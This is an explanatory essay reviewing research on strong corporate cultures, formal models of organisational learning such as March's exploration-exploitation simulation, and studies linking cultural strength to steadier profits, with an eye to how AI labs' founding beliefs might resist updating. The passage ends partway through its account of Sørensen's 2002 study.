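# Strong corporate cultures, reliable performance and slow adaptation: the research and its bearing on AI labs

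## What a strong corporate culture is and why it might slow learning

Corporate culture is the set of values and norms that the members of an organisation share. Values define what is important, and norms define which attitudes and behaviour are appropriate (Chatman and Cha, 2003, *Leading by Leveraging Culture*). Unlike a rule, a norm doesn't need to be written down. Colleagues maintain it by approving of people who follow it and showing displeasure to people who don't. Researchers call a culture strong when its members widely share the same norms and hold them firmly, a usage that comes largely from the management scholars Charles O'Reilly and Jennifer Chatman.

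Shared norms should make a firm's results steadier, because people who agree on how to work make fewer mistakes and spend less time arguing. The same norms may also make the firm slow to learn when its market or technology changes. Both possibilities matter for AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### Consensus, intensity and content

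The word "strong" covers several properties, and a culture can have one without the others. Chatman, Caldwell and colleagues (2014) separated them in *Parsing organizational culture*. One is consensus, which is how far members agree about the organisation's norms, whatever those norms are. Suppose a visitor to a hospital ward asks ten nurses separately to rank speed, thoroughness and friendliness by how much each counts there. If all ten give the same order, consensus is high, but the visitor still doesn't know whether anybody minds when a colleague is careless.

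Norm intensity is how forcefully members hold and enforce a particular norm. Chatman and Cha illustrate it with Chatman's shopping trip to Nordstrom, an American department store with a reputation for service. A sales assistant showed her nine pairs of shoes, none of them right. As she was leaving, a second assistant offered to phone other branches, found the shoes at Macy's, a competitor, and had them sent to her overnight at Nordstrom's expense. She then overheard him tell the first assistant, "You really let us down." He had the same rank as the first assistant and no authority to reprimand anyone.

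Norm content is the behavior that a norm requires. Staff at one firm could hold the norm "be careful" with the same consensus and force as staff at another hold "experiment", and yet behave quite differently. Chatman and colleagues note that staff at the chip maker Intel expected one another to argue fiercely about ideas, a practice the company called "constructive confrontation". Everybody was conforming to a shared norm when they shouted, though an outsider might have taken the shouting for the absence of a common culture.

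A strong culture needs broad consensus across many norms and intensity about the most important of them, usually only one or two. Some firms have intensity but lack consensus. Their marketing staff may care passionately about the features customers ask for while their engineers care just as much about elegant design. Chatman and colleagues call such firms "warring factions". In a "vacuous" culture, everyone knows what top management values but nobody cares much about it. Chatman and Cha believe vacuous cultures are more common than warring factions.

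Not every scholar uses these definitions. In their 2016 review, *Paradigm lost*, Chatman and O'Reilly blamed the field's slow progress on disagreement about what culture is and how to measure it, and they proposed studying norms. Other researchers focus on beliefs, which matters a good deal for AI labs.

### Three expected benefits, and what reliability means

Researchers expect a strong culture to help a company control behavior informally, agree on goals and motivate employees. The Nordstrom story is an example of informal control, because when two assistants watch each other's service, their manager doesn't have to. Formal rules suit predictable situations, and a rulebook is unlikely to cover a customer who wants shoes that only a rival has in stock. Nordstrom simply told new employees to use their good judgment.

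Chatman and Cha use Southwest Airlines as an example of agreement on goals. Its staff prepared a plane for its next flight in 15 minutes, compared with an average of 35 at competitors. Employees from different departments helped each other, and each plane was in use for about 12 hours a day, when the industry average was closer to 9. People who already agree that a fast turnaround matters don't need a meeting to decide whose job it is. But we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference was due to culture, because Southwest also flew a single type of aircraft on short routes, which would speed up turnarounds at any company.

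People are motivated partly by ideals they find worth working for and partly by wanting their colleagues' respect. These motives may not lead them to do what managers want. At Western Electric's Hawthorne plant, the site of some classic studies of factory work, employees had agreed among themselves how much each person should produce, and they shunned anyone who produced more or less. Few workers strayed from this norm, which held down output and presumably kept it steady.

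The research calls this steadiness reliability, meaning low variance in a firm's performance around its expected level, whatever that level is. Suppose two invented firms each report five years of profits. Firm A earns $9 million, $11 million, $10 million, $10 million and $10 million. Firm B loses $10 million, earns $30 million, loses $15 million, earns $25 million and earns $20 million. Both average $10 million a year, but the standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from that average, is about $0.6 million for A and nearly $19 million for B.

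A bank that has lent to both firms receives fixed interest, so it gains nothing from B's best year but may lose its money in a bad one. The same is largely true of a supplier who delivers on credit or has built a workshop to serve B's orders. The order of good and bad years can also decide whether the firm itself survives. If each firm started with $8 million in cash and could borrow no more, B would run out of money in its first year and never reach the $30 million. Shareholders with small stakes in hundreds of companies might reasonably not care about this risk.

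A strong culture makes a firm more reliable because staff catch one another's lapses, don't have to revisit the firm's purpose each time something goes wrong, and work just as hard whoever is supervising. These benefits depend on the familiar way of working still suiting the firm's circumstances. That is less certain when an industry is volatile, meaning that its conditions change a lot. Researchers measure volatility in different ways.

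### How shared norms could get in the way of exploration

The standard terms for this problem come from the organisation theorist March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*. Exploitation is refining and repeating what an organisation already knows how to do. Exploration is searching for new methods, beliefs or purposes, with uncertain returns. A restaurant exploits when it learns to cook its best-selling dish two minutes faster, and explores when it lets a new chef try an unfamiliar cuisine on Mondays. Time and money spent on one activity are not available for the other.

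March thought that organisations drift towards exploitation even when nobody intends it. The faster dish benefits the same kitchen this week, and everyone can see why. The Monday experiment may bring no benefit until next year, if ever, and that benefit may go to another part of the business. Also, the better people become at an activity, the more they gain from it, so they do more of it and improve further. An organisation can therefore become so good at an inferior method that a superior one it hasn't practised looks worse.

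March's drift applies to any organisation. The argument about strong cultures is that shared norms strengthen it. The sociologist Jesper Sørensen reported in 2002 that strong-culture firms lose their extra steadiness in volatile industries, and he attributed the loss to the way such firms learn. The argument concerns how soon people notice a change, whether anyone dissents, and what happens to new ideas.

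People who share a view of their business tend to watch the same indicators and explain away the same anomalies. Schein (1990), in *Organizational Culture*, described how ideas that have served a group well gradually become assumptions that members stop questioning and grow reluctant to discuss. Members also have less reason to check what everyone is sure of. Li and Van den Steen's (2019) review of the economic theory, *Birds of a Feather . . . Enforce Social Norms?*, lists less experimentation and less information gathering among the predicted effects of shared beliefs, along with benefits such as faster coordination and less need for monitoring.

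Managers may notice a change and still fail to learn from it. *The Theory of the Business* (Drucker, 1994) describes how executives at General Motors had assumed since the 1920s that American car buyers fell into stable income groups and would trade up from one to the next. By the late 1970s, buyers were dividing by lifestyle instead, and new production methods had made short runs of varied models profitable. GM's managers knew all this, Drucker wrote, but "simply could not believe it". They automated the old long production runs and lost some $30 billion in the process.

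Dissenters might correct such errors, but a firm with a strong culture tends to have few dissenters. Chatman and Cha advise managers to hire for cultural fit, even if that means accepting somewhat weaker immediate skills, and they warn that recruiters pick people like themselves. Someone who thinks the firm's outlook is mistaken may not get an offer, or may turn one down.

Li and Van den Steen offer an explanation of why those who do join have reason to keep quiet about their doubts. Suppose people in a firm prefer colleagues who think as they do, but can only infer each other's beliefs from behaviour. An employee who has private doubts but wants to fit in will then act as a believer would. If colleagues can also see who rebukes someone who breaks a norm, the doubter has a motive to join in, since staying silent might give the doubts away. As a result, some people enforce a norm they privately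 reject, and agreement looks wider than it is.

On this account, the effect should be greater in organisations that people badly want to belong to and for behaviour that requires little sacrifice from the individual. The account also implies that a culture can change quite suddenly where much of the agreement is for show. Li and Van den Steen support this with verbal reasoning and a very simple mathematical model, and they claim only that norms can arise in this way. But the mechanism would hurt learning in particular, because an organisation can learn little from members who merely repeat what it already believes. March built this point into a formal model.

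A strong culture can also make a firm more likely to reject the new ideas its people do have. According to Drucker, a research team at Xerox built the first personal computer, but the company concluded that it was bound to fail. It had too little memory and speed by the standards of the time. A new method usually looks poor by measures designed for the old one, and it needs help from colleagues whose skills, budgets and standing depend on the old one. In a firm with a weak culture, some department might take it up anyway, but if every department applies the same test, they will probably all reject it.

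Chatman and colleagues accept that many strong cultures work like this, but not that all must. Each part of the argument depends on the assumption that people who conform to the same norm will behave alike. If the norm is to experiment, or to challenge whoever is in charge, conformity produces variety. At Intel, the social pressure that silences doubters elsewhere would have pushed them to speak. This seems logically right, but it leaves open how far the freedom to argue extends. Staff may dispute every product decision without ever questioning the premise on which the company rests.

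### Values and factual beliefs

A premise of that kind is often a factual belief that evidence can show to be false, such as "Customers will go on buying mainframes" (the large central computers on which IBM built its dominance). Evidence doesn't refute a value in the same way, because a value, such as "The customer comes first", is a view about what matters.

The management writer Jim Collins made a related distinction between core values, strategies and practices in the Fortune article *Change is Good* (1995). He wrote that at IBM, customer service was a core value, dominating the mainframe market was a strategy, and wearing white shirts was a practice. In his account, the company stumbled in the late 1980s because it drifted from the value and clung to the strategy and the practice. Collins's test for a core value is whether people would keep it even if they were penalised for it. A factual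 belief should never pass that test, because someone who would keep it whatever the world turned out to be like is no longer treating it as a belief about the world.

In *Preserve the Core/Stimulate Progress*, Jim Collins went further and argued that fixed values make change easier, because once people know what will stay the same, they can experiment more freely with the rest. Disney kept to wholesome entertainment while moving from cartoons to feature films to theme parks. Boeing kept its commitment to leading-edge aviation and risked the company on commercial jets in the 1950s, when military bombers brought in 80% of its business. These examples show that a company can keep its values and revise its beliefs. They are weak evidence that fixed values help, since Collins drew them from companies already famous for lasting success and would not have come across companies that held their values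 just as firmly and failed.

IBM's history also shows that a company can act quickly and still fail to revise a belief, so how fast an organisation moves may not be a good guide to how fast it learns. When the personal computer began to sell, Drucker wrote, IBM's managers accepted it almost overnight and set two competing teams to work on one. Within a couple of years IBM was the world's largest maker of personal computers. But its managers kept their older assumption that a computer is a computer, so that mainframes and personal computers could belong to one business. Drucker thought this assumption paralysed the company a few years later, though this is one observer's reading, made with hindsight.

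Values and beliefs are not always easy to separate. Schein defined culture as a pattern of basic assumptions that a group teaches its new members as the correct way to "perceive, think, and feel", and thought that many of these assumptions had begun as values. A company might start out valuing thorough testing for its own sake, prosper, and come to assume that thorough testing makes customers buy. That belief could be false, and nobody may remember adopting it. Li and Van den Steen define culture as shared beliefs and preferences, so their definition includes factual beliefs.

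Most studies that measure culture, however, measure norms and values. In a typical questionnaire, used by Chatman and colleagues, employees sort 54 statements, such as "fast moving", "being careful" and "having integrity", into nine categories from least to most characteristic of their company. They can complete it without revealing what they expect to happen in technology or the market. Findings from such studies apply to factual beliefs only indirectly, on the assumption that people who share norms also tend to share a picture of the world and defend it in similar ways.

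For AI labs, the worry is mainly about beliefs. The founders of several labs set out explicit convictions about how capable AI would become, what dangers it would bring and which strategy would make it go well. These are founding beliefs, meaning factual claims about technology, risk or strategy on which people set up an organisation, as distinct from their values. Schein counted the strength and clarity of founders' assumptions among the things that make a culture strong, and researchers use "imprinting" to mean the lasting effect of the people and conditions present at an organisation's start. But the evidence about what AI systems can do and how they behave changes within months. A lab's staff could change their minds about which systems are dangerous while still caring just as much about preventing disasters. Updating means changing a belief because of evidence. A lab may also change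 a policy without changing its beliefs, because money runs short, a rival moves first or a new law takes effect, and outsiders can easily mistake this for updating.

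## Formal models: how shared beliefs affect learning in a changing world

Formal models of culture, unlike most questionnaires, deal mainly with factual beliefs. A formal model is a small imaginary world with explicit rules. Researchers work out what follows from the rules by algebra or by running them many times on a computer. The best-known model of culture is in March's 1991 paper distinguishing exploitation from exploration. The people in it start with beliefs no more accurate than guesses, learn a good deal from one another, and stop learning once they all agree.

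### March's organisation and its code

In March's model, the world consists of 30 yes-or-no facts, each set by a coin toss. The organisation has 50 members, who each start with a randomly assigned yes, no or no view on every fact. It also has what March calls a code, the beliefs built into its procedures, norms, rules and forms. The code is like a staff handbook with 30 entries, all blank at first.

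In every period, members learn from the handbook, and the handbook is revised to reflect members' opinions. A member who disagrees with an entry adopts it with a fixed probability, the socialisation rate. At a rate of 0.9, nine in ten dissenters adopt the entry within one period; at 0.1, adoption takes ten periods on average. Revisions to the handbook draw only on what March calls the superior group, the members whose opinions match reality on more of the 30 facts than the handbook does.

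Nobody observes reality directly, and members influence one another only through the handbook. The handbook picks up the superior group's mistakes along with its insights, but it still tends to improve, because people who are right more often overall are more likely than most to be right about any single fact.

How readily an entry changes depends on how lopsided opinion is within the superior group. If most of the group disagrees with an entry, the probability that the entry changes in that period is

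1 − (1 − p)^k

where p is the rate at which the code learns, and k is the number of people in the superior group who disagree with the entry minus the number who agree with it. Read literally, this counts someone with no view as disagreeing. March states the rule only for k above zero. If the majority already agrees with the entry, it stays as it is.

Suppose the handbook entry on whether customers will pay extra for next-day delivery is "no", when in fact they will. Let p be 0.5, and let the superior group have five members, four who believe "yes" and one who believes "no". Then k is 3, and the chance of correcting the entry this period is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%.

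Now suppose the entry survives and one of the four dissenters adopts it. Three people now disagree with the entry and two agree, so k is 1 and the chance of correcting it falls to 50%. Then a second dissenter adopts it. Having lost a correct belief, this person is no longer more accurate than the handbook and drops out of the superior group, which is left split two against two. With k at 0, the formula gives 1 − 0.5⁰, which is zero. The wrong entry can't be corrected while the group stays evenly split, even though two of the best-informed people in the organisation know the right answer.

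The socialisation rate determines how soon this happens. At a rate of 0.1, the probability that all four dissenters keep their beliefs for one period is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. At 0.9 it is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000, so the organisation gets roughly one chance to learn from them.

March ran the simulation 80 times for each combination of settings. The members' beliefs always ended up matching the code on every fact, whether right or wrong, and nothing changed after that. Faster learning made this happen sooner. Final knowledge was highest when the code learned quickly from members who were slow to adopt it. A member who adopts the code usually ends up with more accurate beliefs, since the code is closer to reality than the average member is, but the organisation loses someone who might have corrected the code.

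March also mixed fast learners (with a learning rate of 0.9) and slow ones (0.1). The mixed organisations ended up with more knowledge than uniform ones with the same average rate. The slow learners contributed most of the improvement, but the fast learners gained most of the benefit in individual knowledge, so nobody has a selfish reason to learn slowly. Li and Van den Steen's doubters, who enforce a norm they privately reject, face a similar problem because dissent might help everyone but harm the dissenter.

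### Newcomers and a changing world

An organisation can also get fresh disagreement by replacing people. March gave each member a fixed probability of leaving in each period and replaced those who left with recruits who held random opinions. This lowered the average member's knowledge, because recruits knew less than the people they replaced. Turnover also made the code worse when socialisation was slow, but a moderate amount improved it when socialisation was fast, because a few recruits happened to be right where the code was wrong. Experienced members knew more, but most of what they knew was already in the code.

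March then gave each fact a 2% chance of flipping in every period, or about two flips per fact over 100 periods. Without turnover, the code's accuracy rose to a moderate level, then fell to what guessing would achieve and fluctuated around that level. This happened because everybody agreed with the code by the time the facts had changed, so nobody was left to correct it. When 10% of members left each period, the code stayed moderately accurate throughout. Sørensen drew on this reasoning to explain his finding about volatile industries.

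The benefit of turnover depends on whom the organisation hires. Recruits in March's model have random opinions, and he noted that choosing recruits who already agreed with the code would make turnover much less useful. Hiring for cultural fit, as Chatman and Cha recommend, could have this effect if people who share a firm's norms also share its beliefs about the world. March also saw a conflict of interest. In a changing world, each member does best by staying while others come and go, so members may try to secure their own positions and deny security to newcomers.

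The warning about fast socialisation does not apply at every rate of turnover. Rodan (2005), in *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, rebuilt March's simulation with access to the original program, though he calculated k slightly differently, leaving out people with no view. At very low turnover, fast socialisation reduced knowledge, as March had found. But once more than about 3% of members left per period in a stable world, or about 10% in a changing one, faster socialisation went with more knowledge. Newcomers supplied variety, and fast socialisation helped the organisation cope with losing experienced people. The best rate of turnover raised knowledge by an average of 8% in a stable world and 42% in a changing one.

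A firm with a strong culture that socialises newcomers intensively may still learn well if it keeps hiring people with different views. Intensive socialisation is more of a concern when the firm hires few newcomers, or hires people who already agree with it.

Rodan also let members experiment by replacing one of their beliefs with a random guess. In one version, they could do this only on questions where the code had no entry. In a changing world, this restriction left the organisation with a knowledge score below 10%, on a scale where guessing earns zero and complete accuracy earns 100%. When socialisation was fast, these experiments didn't help. The organisation kept learning only if members were free to experiment on questions where the code already had an entry.

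In the model, the organisation can tell who knows more than the code, even though nobody can see reality. Rodan tested what happens when it can't. If members joined the policy-making group purely by seniority, the organisation learned nothing. Judging people on their whole record, with old successes counting as much as recent ones, also stopped it learning. A real company might also go wrong by treating agreement with its official view as a sign of good judgement, because its policy-making group would then contain nobody who could correct that view.

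### How much exploration does a changing world call for?

March argues that organisations need a balance between exploration and exploitation, and readers often take his paper to show this, but his socialisation results don't. *The Continuum Conception of Exploration and Exploitation* (Chanda, Ray and McKelvey, 2018) points out that slower socialisation, which means more exploration, always did better in the published runs that mixed fast and slow learners. Those runs don't suggest that an intermediate speed is best.

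Chanda and his co-authors then changed the members' initial beliefs, which in March's runs are a third right, a third wrong and a third neutral. When the simulated members started with substantially more wrong beliefs, the result reversed, and faster socialisation produced more organisational knowledge. The organisation still ended up with less than half the knowledge a better-informed one could reach. So preserving disagreement is more useful when the people who disagree have some correct beliefs. Both March and Rodan found that a moderate amount of turnover could be better than none, and Rodan found that too much was always harmful.

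In *Chasing a Moving Target*, Posen and Levinthal (2012) challenged a more basic assumption, that a firm should explore more when its world keeps changing. They noted that March had tried only one rate of change, the 2% above, and tested a wide range with a different model.

The firm in the model is like a gambler facing ten slot machines with unknown odds. Each period it picks one of ten options, such as pricing policies, and sees whether that option succeeds. Its belief about an option is the average of the results so far. The modellers choose how strongly the firm favours the option it currently rates highest. A firm that always picks that option is purely exploiting, and a firm that often picks others is exploring.

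Posen and Levinthal simulated 25,000 firms for 500 periods. In a stable world, firms that explored moderately did best, succeeding in 78% of periods. The firms that explored most had the most accurate beliefs but rarely acted on them. Posen and Levinthal then varied volatility, the chance of a shock in each period, from zero to 32%. Each shock gave every option a 50% chance of getting new odds of success. As shocks became more likely, the best amount of exploration rose slightly while they were still very rare, then fell over most of the range.

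The explanation is that new knowledge also goes out of date. If shocks arrive in 1% of periods, an option keeps its odds for 200 periods on average, so a firm that takes 20 periods to find a good one has plenty of time to benefit from it. If shocks arrive in 32% of periods, the odds last about six periods on average and will probably have changed before the firm has finished testing. Posen and Levinthal also found that firms switched options more often in a volatile world even when their strategy stayed the same. Shocks made formerly good options look worse, so the firm's ratings became too similar for any option to stand out.

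This complicates the case against strong cultures. Even if shared convictions make a firm explore less, that might do little harm in an industry that changes constantly. It should do more harm in one that changes once and stays changed, because a firm that finds the new method can use it for years. A single measure of volatility may not distinguish these two kinds of industry.

In *Pack Light on the Move*, LiCalzi and Marchiori (2014) objected that the firms in Posen and Levinthal's model never discard old evidence. Each firm averages over its whole history, so a long record of success makes it slow to notice that the success has ended. Suppose an option has succeeded in 80 of 100 trials when a shock cuts its chance of success to 20%. The firm will need about 100 more trials before its estimate falls even to 50%.

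LiCalzi and Marchiori let the firms in their model discard old evidence. Once a firm has tried an option at least 30 times, it compares the older half of its results with the newer half. The bigger the gap, the more likely it is to discard the older half. If the success rate has dropped from 80% to 50%, for example, the chance of discarding is 30% each time the firm picks that option. In a further version, the firm also resets its opinion of options it hasn't tried since it last discarded evidence. An option that used to be bad may have become good, and a firm can't find that out if it keeps avoiding the option.

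Both changes helped whenever there was any volatility. In runs of 5,000 periods, firms that averaged all their past results did little better than chance when shocks were frequent. Firms that discarded old results and reconsidered neglected options did best. But in these long runs, the best amount of exploration still fell steadily as shocks became more common, whichever way firms learned, so the results don't support the idea that more change calls for more exploration. The reply casts doubt on Posen and Levinthal's picture of how a firm learns, and on the small rise they found at low volatility, more than on their main conclusion.

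Both papers model the firm as a single learner, so they don't address agreement among colleagues, but they are relevant to founding beliefs. A belief that has worked for years has a lot of old evidence behind it, and people may reasonably cite that record when they resist a few bad results. Whether they are right depends on whether the conditions that produced the record still hold.

How much steadiness a firm should want also depends on what it is competing for. March's 1991 paper contains a separate model in which each firm's performance varies at random and only the best performer wins. Against one rival, a higher average always helps and variability makes no difference. Against several, variability helps, because the winner will probably be a firm that has done exceptionally well. If a perfectly steady firm faced ten rivals whose performance had a standard deviation of 1, it would need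 an average about 0.8 higher than theirs to win as often as any one of them. Against a hundred rivals, it would need an average about 1.7 higher. Steadiness helps a firm avoid coming last, which lenders like, but it may reduce the firm's chance of coming first.

### How a founder's beliefs spread

Members in March's model start with random opinions, but people don't join real companies at random. In a 2010 model by the economist Eric Van den Steen, co-author of the review discussed earlier, hiring and shared experience spread a founder's beliefs.

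The people in his model disagree about which course of action will work, and each thinks their own view is correct. A founder might believe that customers want a cheap product, and have two equally skilled applicants, one who agrees and one who thinks customers want a luxurious product. She can't supervise every decision, and she expects the first applicant to decide well when left alone and the second to decide badly, so she prefers the first. The applicants judge her in the same way, so the one who agrees with her expects the firm to prosper and is keener to join. The firm fills with people who share the founder's beliefs, even though everyone wants good decisions and no one values conformity for its own sake.

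Shared experience then makes their beliefs more alike. The founder's belief determines what the firm tries, and everyone there sees the results. If the founder believes in cheap products, the staff learn about those but very little about luxurious ones. This happens even when the founder is wrong, because a mistaken founder attracts believers in the same way.

The model implies that a successor promoted from inside will change the firm's beliefs little, having come through the same hiring process and seen the same results. An outsider changes the firm more by bringing different beliefs and hiring people who share them. A board that thinks a founding belief is out of date therefore has a reason to look outside, though doing so is a risk if the belief is sound. Finding out how long founders' influence actually lasts requires data on firms followed from their founding.

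Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll developed another model, from 1991 onwards, of how culture passes between people. Brahm and Poblete (2024) describe its main features in *Organizational Culture, Adaptation, and Performance*: members respond both to the culture that management promotes and to their colleagues' beliefs, while people join and leave and the organisation grows. Harrison and Carroll used the model to study which cultures emerge, and how uniform they become, in different kinds of organisation, including Japanese firms with long-term employment, government bureaucracies and American corporations with looser ties to their employees. They did not link culture to performance, so the model does not show whether agreement is good for an organisation.

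### When everyone shares an accurate belief

Brahm and Poblete examine what happens when a strong culture's beliefs are accurate. In their model, all members share the same beliefs about how the world works, such as what customers want and how the firm makes money, and the accuracy of those beliefs varies. In their running example, a sales force that believes customers care only about price will misread a fall in sales when customers have begun to care more about quality.

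In each period the world may change, and only one method of working suits its current state. A member can find the right method by studying the world ("innovation"), which takes a lot of effort. Copying what a randomly chosen colleague did last time ("tradition") takes little effort, but it fails if the colleague used the wrong method or the world has since changed.

Invented numbers can illustrate the dilemma. Suppose the right method is worth 1, innovating subtracts 0.4 from the payoff, copying subtracts 0.1, and 80% of colleagues had the right method last time. Innovating yields 0.6 for certain. Copying yields 0.7 on average if the world is unchanged and loses 0.1 if it has changed, so copying is the better bet as long as the chance of a change is below one in eight.

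Members can't see whether the world has changed, so they watch a signal, such as the number of lost sales, and innovate if it is high enough. More accurate shared beliefs make the signal more informative, which helps them tell a real change from a bad month. Suppose members innovate whenever the signal exceeds 3. In Brahm and Poblete's formulas, that happens only about 5% of the time when nothing has changed. After a change, it happens about 12% of the time with the least accurate beliefs they plot and 74% with the most accurate. In the full model the threshold adjusts as well, but accurate beliefs give the same advantage.

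As beliefs became more accurate, total innovation fell and performance rose. Members innovated more when the world had changed and less when it hadn't, because in stable periods they could safely copy one another, and the methods they copied were better. The paper acknowledges that the gain in performance is close to what the model assumes. The model's contribution is the pattern behind that gain. A well-informed organisation looks conservative most of the time and changes quickly when it needs to, so counting its experiments would be a poor way to recognise it.

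Brahm and Poblete also vary the intensity of prosocial values, or how much the organisation values helping colleagues and contributing to the group. In the model, help makes it easier for a colleague to learn existing methods. A little more emphasis on helping raises performance because good methods spread more easily, but too much makes copying so attractive that members stop checking whether the world has changed. Performance therefore follows an inverted U. In their main example, the weight on prosocial values runs from 0 to 0.6, and performance peaks at about 0.24.

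Members keep gaining beyond that point because they enjoy the recognition that comes with helping. A friendly culture could therefore become more intense than is good for the firm while its members remain content. But accurate beliefs and prosocial values also reinforce each other, since fast sharing is worth more when what people share is correct.

Brahm and Poblete conclude that a strong culture need not come at the expense of adaptation. Their model supports the narrower claim that a united organisation does better with accurate beliefs than with inaccurate ones. Everyone in the model shares the same beliefs and values throughout, so there is no weaker culture to compare with. Brahm and Poblete deliberately set aside March's question of whether the same organisation would do better still with more disagreement.

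The model also holds the accuracy of beliefs constant while the world changes. The paper suggests that the beliefs might be general enough to survive any change, or that members might revise them at no cost. "Customers differ in what they value" could be that general, but a founding belief about how a particular technology will develop might not be. If a change in the world makes such a belief false, the belief can't help anyone notice that change. Members in the model also don't know how accurate their beliefs are, so a united organisation would feel much the same to them whether its theory was good or bad.

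### Comparing the models

The models reach different conclusions partly because their authors put different things into them.

| Model | Do members disagree? | How does new knowledge get in? |
|---|---|---|
| March | Yes, until socialisation removes the disagreement | Some members happen to know more than the code |
| Posen and Levinthal | No, the firm is a single learner | The firm tries options and sees the results |
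| Van den Steen | Yes, but hiring and shared experience reduce it | Staff see the results of what the manager chose to try |
| Brahm and Poblete | No, all share the same beliefs and values | Members pay to study the world |

In March's model, an organisation gets stuck because its members learn about reality only through each other. In Brahm and Poblete's model, members can always find the right answer if they make the effort, so agreement does much less damage. Real firms are somewhere in between. A retailer can check many of its beliefs against daily sales figures. But beliefs about rare disasters, or about what a technology will be able to do in ten years, may go untested for a long time, so March's warning should apply more strongly to them.

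A simulation can show that a result follows from its assumptions, and it can disprove a claim that something is always true. March showed that sensible learning by individuals can leave their organisation stuck. Posen and Levinthal showed that more change in the environment does not always call for more exploration. Both results were easy to miss when the arguments were only verbal.

Simulations can't establish that real companies work this way, or how large an effect would be. The periods in March's model don't correspond to any length of real time, and nobody can work out a company's socialisation rate from its personnel records, so a manager can't use the finding that 10% turnover kept the code accurate to decide how many people to replace this year. Some results may also reflect the model rather than organisations. Rodan found that learning in a changing world peaked at two separate levels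 of experimentation, but he could find no theoretical explanation and thought this might be an artefact.

Results that survive changes in a model's set-up deserve more trust. The advantage of slow socialisation vanished when Rodan added enough turnover and reversed when Chanda and his co-authors started with less knowledgeable members. In both March's simulation and Rodan's, complete agreement was dangerous in a changing world when there were no newcomers and no experiments on settled questions, but both simulations belong to one family of models. Brahm and Poblete knew of no large quantitative study that had thoroughly tested whether firms with more accurate shared beliefs adapt better, most likely because the accuracy of beliefs is so hard to measure across many organisations.

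## Ratings by rival executives: strong cultures and steadier profits

To test ideas like these on real companies, researchers first need to know which companies have strong cultures. In the late 1980s John Kotter and James Heskett, two professors at Harvard Business School, asked senior executives which of their competitors had them. Several research teams have reused the answers. The claims that strong cultures make profits steadier and that this advantage disappears in volatile industries are largely based on these answers.

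### How Kotter and Heskett measured strength

Kotter and Heskett (1992) wrote *Corporate Culture and Performance* in response to a run of best-selling management books. The most successful, *In Search of Excellence*, looked for practices that 43 outstanding American companies had in common. Because it covered only companies that were doing well, it couldn't show whether less successful ones did the same things. The 43 also didn't stay outstanding for long. Rosenzweig (2007), in *Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance*, found usable figures for 35 of them, and 30 of those became less profitable over the next five years.

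Kotter and Heskett instead took the nine or ten largest firms in each of 22 US industries, 207 in all, whether or not they were doing well. They asked the top six officers of each firm to rate the cultures of their competitors. According to Marchetti and Puranam (2022), in *Organizational cultural strength as the negative cross-entropy of mindshare*, a firm earned a high rating if its managers commonly spoke of the company's "style", it had made its values clear and tried to get managers to follow them, and it kept to long-standing policies and practices.

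An airline's finance director filling in the form might give a high score to a rival whose managers, she knows, like to talk about "the way we do things here". She has also seen its printed credo and noticed that its policy on routes outlasted two chief executives. She might give a low score to another rival that has reorganised itself under each new boss and that nobody who works there seems able to describe.

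Executives have less reason to flatter a rival than their own company, and averaging several people's ratings reduces the effect of one person's grudge. But competitors see a firm from outside and mostly meet its senior people, so they can hardly know whether its engineers and sales staff would rank its norms in the same order. Marchetti and Puranam classify the ratings as a measure of intensity rather than consensus. The ratings also don't record what the norms are.

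The scale doesn't cover factual beliefs either. A company founded a few years ago could hardly score well on having long-standing policies, even if its staff strongly agreed with one another. The scale suits an established car maker much better than an AI lab.

Kotter and Heskett compared the ratings with the firms' financial records. A notice of the book in Kirkus Reviews (1992) lists the measures as growth in net income, return on invested capital and the rise in share price. Across industries, firms with stronger cultures did better on average, but Kotter and Heskett rejected the popular view that a strong culture is enough for excellent results. They then studied 20 firms whose cultures seemed to have harmed them, and wrote that strong cultures can lead intelligent people "to walk, in concert, off a cliff". They also conceded that research of this kind was "almost impossible to do with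 great rigor".

The book's most dramatic figures come from a different comparison. Over eleven years, firms whose cultures emphasised customers, stockholders and employees, along with leadership from managers at every level, increased their revenues by an average of 682%, compared with 166% for firms without such cultures. Because the two groups differed in the content of their norms, these figures are not evidence about the effect of cultural strength.

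### Where a strong culture pays

An average across industries can hide large differences between them. In *Contingent Organization as a Network Theory* (1994), the sociologist Ronald Burt and his co-authors compared firms by their performance, the strength of their culture and the network structure of their market (how producers are tied to suppliers and customers). They found that a strong culture gave firms no advantage in one market but was an asset in more competitive ones.

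An article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, illustrates the point with two imaginary consultants. One studies ten beverage firms because he knows people in the business. Competition there is weak, and he finds that strong-culture firms do no better than the rest, so he advises his clients not to waste money on culture. The other studies ten clothing makers, who compete hard. She finds that strong-culture firms do better and advises all her clients to build strong cultures. Both consultants describe their samples correctly, but their advice may not suit clients in other industries.

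The market share of the largest firms can be a misleading measure of competition. Many small rivals should compete harder than a few big ones, but profits in American estate agency are high even though the largest firms handle only a small share of sales. Personal referrals, dominant local brokers and city and state regulations all influence who gets to sell what.

Burt, Guilarte and colleagues (2000), in *Competition, contingency, and the external structure of markets*, therefore inferred what they called effective competition from profit margins. If producers earn more than the visible structure of their market predicts, something must be sheltering them from competition. When they applied this measure to Kotter and Heskett's data, the value of a strong culture again depended on the market. They warned that an inferred quantity is easier to misinterpret than one that people can count.

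Lower costs probably explain the pattern. According to the Chicago Booth article, a strong culture reduces a firm's costs, for example by reducing the need for supervision. Where firms sell similar products at similar prices, these savings may decide which of them make a profit. Even a badly coordinated firm can be comfortably profitable in a market sheltered from competition. The article also describes culture as irrelevant to performance in complex, dynamic markets.

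That last remark comes close to addressing volatility, but competition and volatility are different. Coal producers may compete fiercely for decades while mining and selling coal in much the same way, and a pharmaceutical company with few direct rivals may still see its main product become obsolete within a year.

### Sørensen's test of steadiness

In *The strength of corporate culture and the reliability of firm performance*, Sørensen (2002) asked whether the earnings of strong-culture firms vary less, whereas Kotter and Heskett had asked whether such firms earn more. He expected these firms to perform more steadily as long as small improvements to familiar methods were enough, but to struggle when conditions changed a lot.

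Sørensen matched Kotter and Heskett's ratings with the financial results of about 135 firms in 18 industries from 1979 to 1984. He measured performance by return on invested capital (the profit a firm makes on each dollar that lenders and shareholders have put into it) and operating cash flow (the money its ordinary business brings in). Cash flow is a useful check on return on capital because managers have some freedom over when they record a profit but less over when a customer's payment arrives.

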